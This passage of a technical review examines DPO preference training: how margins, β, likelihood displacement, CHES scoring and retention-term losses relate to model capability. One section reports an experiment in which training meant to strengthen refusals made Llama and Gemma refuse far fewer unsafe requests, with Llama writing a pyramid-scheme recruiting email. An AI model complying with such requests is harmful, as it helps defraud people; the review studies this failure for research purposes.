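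| Long answers, held out | 7.92 | 2.32 | 3.4 |
| Tool calls, held out | 4.75 | 3.87 | 1.2 |

The long answers have a wider margin than the tool calls at 4 bits, but a narrower one at 16 bits. The precision also affects how much the margin grows late in training. Between the margin-5 checkpoint and the end of training, the average margin on the training pairs rose from 5.08 to 7.12 at 4 bits, but only from 2.81 to 2.95 at 16 bits.

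The 4-bit margins are the right ones to compare with the accuracy figures, because the optimiser and the ability tests both used the 4-bit model. But if a developer trains at 4 bits and deploys at 16, the logged margins come from a somewhat different model than the one deployed. Nobody should treat a margin of 3 as a general danger point, because the same checkpoints have an average margin of 2.2 at 16 bits, and other datasets would probably shift the number again. Mahadik and colleagues found that even the best learning rate and β for DPO did not carry over from one dataset to another.

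### What could have damaged routing

Yuan suspects that the style of the preferred answers is the cause. Most pairs train the model to write at length, which conflicts with outputting only a label. If this is right, extraction and JSON calls conflict less with that training.

Three tasks are too few to test this. Extraction may have kept working for a different reason, since at least 81 of its 160 questions involve the same company and filing section as a source document for a preference pair. Ordinary forgetting is another possible explanation, because the supervised fine-tuning data included 130 routing examples and the preference data included none. But neither dataset had any examples in the extraction format, and extraction still worked.

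The experiment also lacks a run without the retention term. This matters because the retention term trains the model on long answers and tool calls, and that training alone could have damaged routing. A run with only the retention term would test this possibility, and a run with only the DPO loss would show whether suppressing the dispreferred responses is enough to cause the damage. Without these runs, Yuan's results are good evidence that a large and general margin can coexist with a severe loss of ability, but they provide little evidence about whether the margin caused that loss.

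### Thirteen values of β

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, compared runs across 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, instead of following a single run. The experiment used three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5). Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and had 200 LoRA updates, each on four preference pairs.

Pollanen's main result is a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and logic scores in LLaMA-2. Runs with wider margins were worse at logic, and the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). In Mistral, the same correlation was +0.27, which is compatible with no relationship given only 13 points. Pollanen also reports that the margin correlates at −0.70 with Mistral's format score and −0.64 with its handling of negated questions. The format correlation weakens to about −0.57 without the run at the lowest β.

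The scores need some caution. Pollanen used 14 probes, while most capability tests have hundreds of questions. The probes covered five skills: logic and arithmetic (three each), format (four), and negation and resisting a user's false claims (two each). The model doesn't write anything, because a probe's score is the difference between the per-token log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. This is close to ranking accuracy and has the same limits as a measure of what a model would produce.

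The logic score averages only three probes, so it can hide large differences between them. At β = 0.01, Mistral's logic score was +0.04, the average of +2.38 on one syllogism, −0.62 on another and −1.62 on a question about ordering. Its best logic score in the sweep was +0.16, and a drop of 0.5 on one probe would have made it negative. At β = 0.006, the score's standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.13.

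The LLaMA-2 result has a different weakness. Pollanen describes the model's logic score as frozen because it stayed negative throughout and hardly changed with β. A correlation measures how consistently two quantities change together, so it can be near −1 even when one of them barely changes. The correlation of −0.91 could therefore reflect a loss of ability too small to notice.

Pollanen's text and table also disagree in places. According to the text, Mistral's margin dips in the narrow range of β where its logic score is positive, so a developer selecting by margin would reject the best model for logic. In the table, the margin does fall to 5.3 and 4.5 at two of the three values of β with positive logic scores, but at the best one, β = 0.008, it is 7.3, the second widest of the 13. The dip therefore doesn't explain why a developer selecting by margin would miss the best model for logic.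 They would miss it because the widest margin, 8.3, is at β = 0.1, where the logic score is −0.38.

Similarly, the text describes the value for logic at β = 0.02 as strongly negative, but the table gives −0.02. Mistral did best at that β on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems and the one test where the model had to produce worked answers. The margin there was 5.0, the median of the sweep, so the widest margin was not the best on this test either.

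### Whether the margin's unit changes with β

Pollanen calls β "alignment pressure" and interprets a larger value as a stronger push towards the preferences. In the standard derivation, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. These interpretations imply opposite answers about which runs in the sweep moved furthest from the reference model. The margins could show which is right if it were clear whether they include the factor β. DPO libraries usually include it in the margin they log, but Pollanen gives no formula.

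*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows how much the unit matters. Its sweep covered 14 values of β at a fixed learning rate, using Qwen3-4B and HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The table gives five of those values.

| β | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the raw gap | 16.2 | 152 | 75.1 | 29.4 | 12.3 |
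| Margin (β times the change) | 0.008 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 3.69 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.042 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.010 |

The margin is largest at β = 0.3, where training has barely changed the model, but the raw gap and the KL divergence peak near β = 0.0025.

The peak arises because β does two jobs. With Δ for the change in the raw gap, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to Δ is β·σ(−βΔ). The β in front makes every update smaller when β is small, and the β inside makes the gradient fade sooner when β is large. If training effectively stops once the gradient drops below some small value τ, it stops at

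Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1),

which is largest when β is about 4.6τ. For β below 2τ, the gradient is too weak from the start and the model hardly moves. Kruzhilov's measurements follow the shape of this curve, although the average gap is only about a third as high as the formula gives.

That sweep used plain gradient descent. Pollanen used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels the β that multiplies them. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation fails only when β is around 0.00001 or less, far below the values in Pollanen's sweep. With AdamW, the raw gap should therefore grow less at larger β.

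Pollanen's margins for Mistral do the opposite at first, rising from 1.4 at β = 0.0005 to 7.3 at β = 0.008. If they include the factor β, dividing it out gives a much more regular picture:

| β | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported margin | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Margin divided by β | 2,800 | 3,100 | 1,450 | 913 | 530 | 250 | 83 |
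| Logic score | −0.40 | −0.65 | −0.33 | +0.16 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.38 |

Apart from the first two values, the third row falls steadily over all 13 settings, as the theory predicts. A gap as large as 2,800 is plausible, because Yuan's runs, with the same learning rate and a similar number of updates, reached 14 per token, which would come to 2,800 for a 200-token response. So the reported margins probably include β. Mistral's format score fits this reading badly, because it is by far the best at β = 0.0005, where the model would have moved almost as far as it did at any setting. The paper leaves the question open, since it gives no probe scores for the untrained model and does not name the preference dataset.

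Calculated from the table, the correlation between Mistral's logic score and the reported margin is about +0.26, but it is −0.61 when the margin is divided by β. The same 13 models therefore show either a weak positive relationship or a fairly strong negative one, depending on a scaling factor that the paper does not state. The paper does not list LLaMA-2's margin at each β, so checking the −0.91 in the same way would require the raw outputs, which Pollanen provides in an online repository.

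Other results fit β's standard role better than Pollanen's do. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a small sweep on Ministral-8B. Accuracy on a legal test was 70.1 per cent at β = 0.01, 71.8 per cent at β = 0.05 and highest at β = 0.1. The paper attributes the low score at 0.01 to the model losing its ability to follow instructions. Such damage would be expected when a small β lets a model drift, but the sweep used a single seed and the differences are small.

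Reward accuracy avoids the problem of units but has its own bias. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) used reward accuracy on validation data to choose β for models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and this selected the smallest value, 0.01, every time. In the sweeps by Kruzhilov and Pollanen, the largest β gave the widest margin. A developer choosing β from the training log could therefore pick the smallest or the largest value, depending on whether they used reward accuracy or the margin.

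### The path-dependence test

Pollanen also asked whether damage from one value of β persists after β changes. In one set of Mistral runs, the model trained for 200 updates at β = 0.01. In the other, it trained for 200 updates at β = 0.02, then 200 more at β = 0.01. Each set had five seeds.

| Probe score | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
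| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that time at a higher β leaves lasting damage. But the second set of runs was also twice as long, and no comparison run used β = 0.01 for all 400 updates. Longer training can itself make a model worse, as the checkpoint studies found, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier β. The evidence is also thin. A rank-based test of the logic result gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. At the same β and training length, the score for resisting false claims was +1.25 in the main sweep but averaged −0.75 here, a bigger difference than that between the two paths.

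### Sweeps that measured preference

Neither Yuan nor Pollanen had people or a model judge compare the outputs, so their results are limited evidence about quality as measured by win rate. A router that invents labels is useless to the program that depends on it, but readers might well have preferred the trained model's analyses to the original model's, because Yuan's training data favored long, detailed analysis.

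Two other sweeps did use win rates. *RePO* (2025) tested a loss that stops training on a pair once its margin passes a threshold, so a higher threshold lets margins grow wider. Across six thresholds on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4 win rates rose and then fell as the average margin grew, much as in the 2024 experiments that varied β.

Kruzhilov's comparison is more direct because its two settings had almost the same logged loss. One set of runs on UltraFeedback used β = 0.01, and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. After the first epoch, their average validation losses never differed by more than 0.005. Yet the models trained with β = 0.01 had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and the two settings' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

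## Experiments that trace where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, designed experiments to show which responses gain the probability that a preferred response loses. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses between the start and end of training, while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

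### One prompt with one-word answers

In their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with single-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 DPO steps on one of them with β = 0.1. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

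| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

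When the two answers were opposites, the notable gains in probability went to variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When the answers were close in meaning, some probability went to tokens that contradicted both.

The contradiction was brief. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps of training on "No" over "Never". By step 25, nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a space in front, so the model was giving the right answer in a slightly different form. The published figures don't show how much of the fall from 0.85 to 0.01 went to "Yes" and how much to these variants. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" was 0.84 higher at the end of training than at the start. Its fall to 0.44 was therefore temporary and doesn't meet the paper's definition of displacement, which compares the start with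 the end. The fall for "Sure" in Llama-3-8B was also temporary, and at step five each of the contrary tokens was among the three that gained the most probability in only one of the five stable runs.

These experiments still show that displacement can happen without long answers, conflicting examples or a small model. It can also happen without prior fine-tuning, which *From r to Q* had suggested as the cause. Without it, however, OLMo-1B's largest fall in the probability of "No" was only from 0.98 to 0.85, and the probability of "Yes" did not rise notably.

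### How training on "No" over "Never" can favour "Yes"

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden embedding vector h. Each token z has an unembedding vector W_z, and its raw score is the inner product W_z·h. A DPO step that trains the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, which raises the score of any token whose vector points that way. If the vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, the subtraction cancels what they share, and the remaining direction may be largely unrelated to "No".

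A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show this. Suppose h is (0.53, 0.71) and the model takes one step of size 0.01.

| Token | Vector | Inner product with W_No − W_Never | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Never | (4, −2) | −16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Yes | (−2, 4) | 20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The difference between the first two vectors is (−2, 4), which is the vector for "Yes". The score of "No" rises, but the score of "Yes" rises more, so "No" loses probability even though its lead over "Never" grows. Real vectors don't line up this neatly, but in all six cases in the previous table, the part of the difference perpendicular to the preferred token's vector was longer than the part along it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the part along the vector had length 0.16.

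This account requires h to move. Razin and colleagues prove that if training on one prompt changed only the token vectors and left h fixed, the probability of a preferred one-token answer could never fall. The squeezing effect alone therefore can't explain displacement in that setting, because the upward push on the preferred token cancels it.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their influence in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let P be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and let D be the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

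CHES = P·D − ‖P‖².

The first term is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. The second term subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. If P is (2, 0), a dispreferred response with D = (3, 1) gives a score of 6 − 4 = 2, and one with D = (0, 3) gives 0 − 4 = −4. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred likelihood. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, but it uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. Computing it therefore requires one pass of the model over the data and no training.

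The score simplifies the theorem behind it by setting every coefficient to 1. In the theorem, each inner product between two positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues measured the coefficients in three models and two datasets and found that a little over 69 per cent were positive on average, so the simplification gets the sign wrong for a substantial minority. The theorem also assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes the change at one instant, not over a whole run.

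The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The preferred likelihood fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other similarity measures did not predict the falls: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings.

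Length may explain some of this success. Hidden embeddings nearly always have positive inner products, so a long dispreferred response raises the score regardless of its content. One high-scoring pair consists of a 268-token guide to braiding hair and a 564-token one, while one low-scoring pair consists of a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer. Razin and colleagues did not test relative length as an alternative predictor, but they filtered data with a length-normalised version of the score, which uses averages instead of sums.

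### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

The refusal experiment tested whether displacement could do practical harm. It used 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse such requests. The two models trained, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs for one epoch, or about a dozen updates, holding back 15 per cent of the requests for testing.

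The training was meant only to strengthen refusal, yet on the training requests Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, with similar falls on the test requests. One request asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were both refusals in almost the same words, but after training the model wrote the email.

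Both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the requests, so most of the training pairs resembled the preference for "No" over "Never". Training only on the pairs with two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, which is the clearest evidence that similar pairs can cause this damage. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals had the same effect, but that is less surprising because the preferred answer in those pairs complies with the request.

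The learning rate may have made the collapse worse. Razin and colleagues chose the largest of five values at which the loss ended lower than it began, and they don't report refusal rates for the others. They used a falling loss as the test for stable training, but the models that passed it became less safe.

### Filtering by CHES score compared with a retention term

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. One added a retention term to the loss. Another kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third replaced the models' own answers with human-labelled "gold" pairs, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal. The table shows the change in the summed log-probability of the preferred responses.

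| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with retention term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the retention term |

The preferred likelihood fell substantially in both the first and last rows, but refusals became rarer in one and more common in the other. The retention term reversed the fall in likelihood but produced a smaller improvement than filtering did. With IPO, the preferred likelihood also fell on both the original and the filtered pairs. So a developer can't tell whether a change is harmful or useful just from whether the preferred likelihood fell.

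The size of the fall might help identify harmful runs, since it was larger in the harmful run for both models. Two comparisons are too few to establish a threshold, and Llama's fall of 48.1 had a standard deviation of 22.1 across runs.

The comparison is weaker evidence about which remedy is best. Five per cent of the training pairs is about 18, little more than half of one batch, so the filtered models had far less training as well as different data. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Filtering worked only when it discarded at least 85 per cent of the pairs. The lowest-scoring pairs also tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer who already had those labels might get much of the benefit by keeping only such pairs, without computing the score. The retention term was tested fairly, since its weight was the best of three, judged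 by refusal rate on the training requests. The gold run is harder to compare because its learning rate was a fifth of the other runs'.

### How far this applies to ordinary training data

The refusal data were unusual in two ways. Most pairs contained two answers of the same kind, and the opposite kind, compliance, was clearly bad. The first condition could arise elsewhere because developers often train on pairs written by the model itself, especially when they repeat preference training in rounds. The second is rarer. A request for a workout plan has thousands of acceptable answers, and a model that moves from one to another is no worse. Mathematics is closer to the refusal case because few answers are correct, and Razin and colleagues suggest that almost any displacement there is harmful.

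Displacement also occurs on ordinary prompts. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses dropped markedly on held-out test data after DPO. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common, and they point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. That inference is reasonable given the training results, but nobody traced where the probability went in those cases.

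Two smaller experiments traced some of the lost probability. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a single update on one pair also raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one and barely affected unrelated responses. The paper calls this "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement, in which case those gains would be largely benign. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred likelihood rose and the dispreferred likelihood fell, as intended, but a third, non-preferred output that was already likely before DPO also gained probability, so a rising preferred likelihood doesn't rule out harm.

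### Later tests on similar pairs

Razin and colleagues left open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction-following. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested it on Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback and found that it did not help. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4 per cent for plain DPO, 8.1 per cent when they kept 90 per cent of the pairs, and 6.2 per cent when they kept half. Uncorrected win rates also fell, from 16.8 per cent to 13.9 and 11.9 per cent. Adding a retention term to DPO gave a length-corrected win rate of only 4.3 per cent. Scoring the pairs for filtering took about 50 minutes, longer than the roughly 40 minutes needed to train on all of them with the same eight processors.

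These results fit the view that displacement on ordinary chat data is mostly harmless, and that removing its sources therefore mainly removes useful examples, but they aren't conclusive. Pang and colleagues used a checkpoint released by another group as the plain DPO model instead of training one alongside the filtered versions. The standard error of that model's uncorrected win rate was about 1.3 points, so the smaller drop could be noise. The comparison also reports only win rates, so it's unclear whether filtering reduced displacement at all.

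*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026; not the Chen group that audited ranking accuracy) tests a different way of handling difficult pairs. It selects pairs whose two responses have summed log-likelihoods within 3 of each other under the reference model. Its method, ComPO, is "zeroth-order", meaning that it doesn't compute gradients. ComPO makes well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely. It then combines the changes into one update, moving towards those that pass both checks and away from the rest. A change that lowered both likelihoods could satisfy DPO but would fail ComPO's test.

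The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows the previous column's model after further training with ComPO on 100 of the pairs left out of DPO.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without small-gap pairs | Then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
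| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

Removing the small-gap pairs made little difference, but using them with ComPO raised the win rate for all four models. Mistral 7B Instruct was one clear exception on Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark, where it scored 14.4 per cent with DPO and 10.5 per cent after ComPO. Peter Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's shorter answers may be the reason, since Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

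The gains are weak evidence that displacement had been holding the models back. ComPO reached 27.0 per cent when it started from a Mistral model that DPO had trained on every pair, and 27.1 per cent when it started from the model trained without the small-gap pairs, so DPO's earlier use of those pairs had apparently done little damage. The likelihood checks cover single pairs and tiny changes. In one Llama trial, the preferred log-likelihood rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the dispreferred one fell from −47.41 to −47.52. They show that the update can move both likelihoods in the intended directions, but they don't trace the probability of any other response. The paper suggests that the CHES score might identify difficult pairs more accurately than a small likelihood gap does, but it doesn't test the score.

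## Experiments that keep the preferred response likely

A mathematics problem, unlike a chat request, has few correct answers, so Razin and colleagues expect almost any displacement there to be harmful. In a typical GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. The only correct answer is 72. If training that keeps the preferred response likely improves models on any task, it should improve them on mathematics.

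The argument has a gap, because a problem with one right answer can have many correct written solutions. A model that shifts probability from "the total is 72" to "so she sold 72" makes the first solution less likely without becoming less accurate. The drop is harmful when it affects a step in the working, such as the 24 clips sold in May. The log-likelihood of the whole solution adds both kinds of drop together.

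### Retention terms, DPO-Positive and ORPO

Three well-known changes to the loss push up the preferred response's likelihood. In the formulas, m is the DPO margin, |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and p is a response's average probability per token, π(y|x)^(1/|y|).

| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO with a retention term | −log σ(m) − α · log π(y_w\|x) / \|y_w\| |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ( m − βλ · max(0, log[ π_ref(y_w\|x) / π(y_w\|x) ]) ) |
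| ORPO | −log p_w − λ · log σ( log[p_w / (1 − p_w)] − log[p_l / (1 − p_l)] ) |

The retention term pushes up the likelihood of the preferred response with the same weight throughout training. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so the retention term dominates on pairs the model already separates well.

DPO-Positive, from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), adds a term to DPO that is zero unless the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. In the first worked example, with β = 0.1, the preferred log-likelihood fell by 15 and the DPO loss was 0.096. DPO-Positive with λ = 1 subtracts 1.5 from the margin of 2.3, which raises the loss to 0.371. With λ = 5, the loss is 5.21, far above its starting value of 0.693. If the preferred response had become more likely and the margin were the same, the loss would still be 0.096.

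When the preferred response's likelihood is below the floor, DPO-Positive gives its gradient 1 + λ times the weight of the other response's gradient. This can reverse the effect of gradient entanglement. In the earlier example with squared gradient norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, a DPO step changed the preferred log-likelihood by −0.5. With λ = 1, the change is +0.5, but the raw gap grows by 1.5 instead of 2.

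ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) has no reference model. The first term of its loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, and the second term favors higher odds for that response than for the rejected one. When ORPO beats DPO, the supervised term alone could therefore be responsible.

### The retention term in mathematical reasoning

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024; a different Pang group tested CHES filtering) provides the best-known evidence for a retention term. The researchers had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. The table shows accuracy after one round of training, with α = 1 for the retention term.

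| Training | Accuracy (%) | Preferred likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | – |
| DPO | 61.8 | fell |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | rose |
| The same fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3 | fell during DPO |
| DPO with retention term | 73.1 | rose |

The retention term raised accuracy by 11.3 points, about six times the standard error for a test of 1,319 problems. The margin kept widening with and without the term, so its growth did not indicate the difference in accuracy. After three more rounds, each using new pairs from the latest model, accuracy reached 81.6 per cent.

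The fourth row is the best evidence that the likelihood itself matters. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy to 65.2 per cent, and DPO then lowered both accuracy and the likelihood of the preferred responses. Without displacement, it's hard to explain why training a model to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones would make it worse at mathematics.

However, the retention term is a supervised loss on correct solutions, so it may have helped mainly by teaching the model to solve problems. The higher likelihood would then be a by-product. This simpler explanation also fits the table. DPO alone gained 6.2 points over the untrained model and fine-tuning alone gained 9.6, and their sum of 15.8 is close to the combined loss's gain of 17.5. Raising the preferred likelihood is also not enough by itself. Fine-tuning alone did this, but it raised the likelihood of the incorrect solutions almost as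 much and finished 8 points behind the combined loss.

Meta used the same kind of term, with a weight of 0.2, when it trained its Llama 3 models with DPO in 2024. It reported that the term preserved the desired formatting and kept the preferred likelihood from falling, and it cited Pang's result. Meta therefore found the term useful, but it published no scores for a model trained without it. Such a term also protects only what the preferred responses contain, as the loss of routing accuracy in Yuan's work showed.

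### Twenty variants of DPO on the same problems

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants, including DPO-Positive and ORPO. All runs trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on pairs made from its own attempts at GSM8K problems, with the same optimiser and learning rate and five random seeds per method. Each variant used its published default settings. The table gives five of the twenty results.

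| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO and DPO-Positive came first and second of the twenty. With 19 comparisons, one or two differences can look significant by chance, so Li required p < 0.0026 (0.05/19). Only SimPO's loss met this threshold. Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains.

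That conclusion is too strong for five seeds. Li states that the design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, or 0.8 standard deviations. This can't be right, because ORPO's difference was 2.48 standard deviations and still missed the threshold. By a standard power calculation, a difference would have to be about 3.4 standard deviations for five runs per method to have that chance of detecting it, which is 7 or 8 points at the spread seen for DPO. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, it would still have to be more than 4 points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, also uncorrected, run from about 0.8 to 6.9 points for DPO-Positive and from 1.3 to 6.9 for ORPO. The results are compatible with both a gain too small to matter and one that a developer would very much want.

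The five seeds may provide less evidence than five independent runs would, because a software fault gave many of Li's runs the same data order regardless of seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss. Their accuracies still varied, so it is unclear how much of that variation comes from differences in training.

Li's results also don't show why the two leading methods did well. The paper reports no preferred likelihoods. In a separate set of runs at the same size, supervised fine-tuning alone reached 54.4 per cent, slightly above ORPO. ORPO's supervised part alone would therefore be expected to give about the same advantage over DPO.

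The ranking changed with model size when Li tested five of the offline methods at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One of the five, KTO, learns from single responses labelled good or bad. For the last row, a more lenient program found the final answer in the model's text.

| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning | IPO | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 54.4 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
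| 7B, lenient scoring | 80.3 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 81.0 |

SimPO went from last at 1.5B to first at 7B under strict scoring, but with lenient scoring DPO leads at 7B by 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning fell from first to last under both scoring rules, and with strict scoring it improved the 7B model by only 0.6 points. Larger models may already have the skills that training on correct solutions would teach, which would leave a retention term less to add. This is a guess, because Li did not test ORPO or DPO-Positive at 7B. The 7B runs also used LoRA, while the 1.5B runs trained all the weights, although a check at 3B found little difference between the two.

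### Scoring each solution separately

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that DPO's comparison is the wrong objective for reasoning. In creative writing, they say, it is enough for one response to be better than another, but a mathematical solution is right or wrong, so training should make the right one more likely and the wrong one less likely. DPO can lower its loss just by making the wrong one less likely.

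Their alternative treats the two implicit rewards, r_w and r_l, as separate yes-or-no predictions:

L = −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l).

This loss starts at 1.386. In the worked example, where the rewards ended at −1.5 and −3.8, it rises to 1.72, although the DPO loss falls. With rewards of +0.5 and −1.8, which give the same margin, it falls to 0.63. This binary loss therefore penalizes displacement, unlike the DPO loss.

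To test it, Lin and Han collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible. They trained on about 4,000 pairs of wrong and corrected solutions and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
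| Fine-tuning on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| First half of the binary loss only | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| Binary loss | 51.5 | 85.8 |
| Binary loss with a moving threshold | 52.1 | 84.8 |

When Lin and Han replaced DPO with binary losses, mathematics scores rose by about 5 points. Under DPO, the preferred reward did not keep growing, while the dispreferred reward fell sharply. So quality and preferred likelihood improved together in this experiment.

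Raising the preferred reward does not guarantee a better model. The run in the fourth row, which used only −log σ(r_w), raised that reward, but the model ended slightly worse at mathematics than it began. Lin and Han attribute this to the text that the corrected and mistaken solutions share. Making the corrected solution more likely also makes the mistaken one more likely, so the model needs the second half of the loss to learn where they differ.

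The best method also fits the paper's argument less well than the plain binary loss does. It subtracts a running average of all the rewards, δ, from each reward before computing the loss. If every reward in a batch falls by the same amount, δ eventually falls with them and the loss returns to its former value. In the worked example, with δ at the midpoint of the two rewards, the displaced and undisplaced cases both give a loss of 0.55. The method therefore does not require the preferred reward to stay above zero, although it produced higher preferred rewards than the plain binary loss. The experiment supports treating right and wrong solutions separately, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a high preferred likelihood.

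### SquaredPO

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL penalty from which Rafailov's group derived DPO. It shows that the same loss also follows from an optimisation problem with a weaker penalty, which applies only to responses in the dataset. If some unseen response scores at least as well as those in the dataset, every optimal solution to this weaker problem gives each dataset response at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its probability under the reference model.

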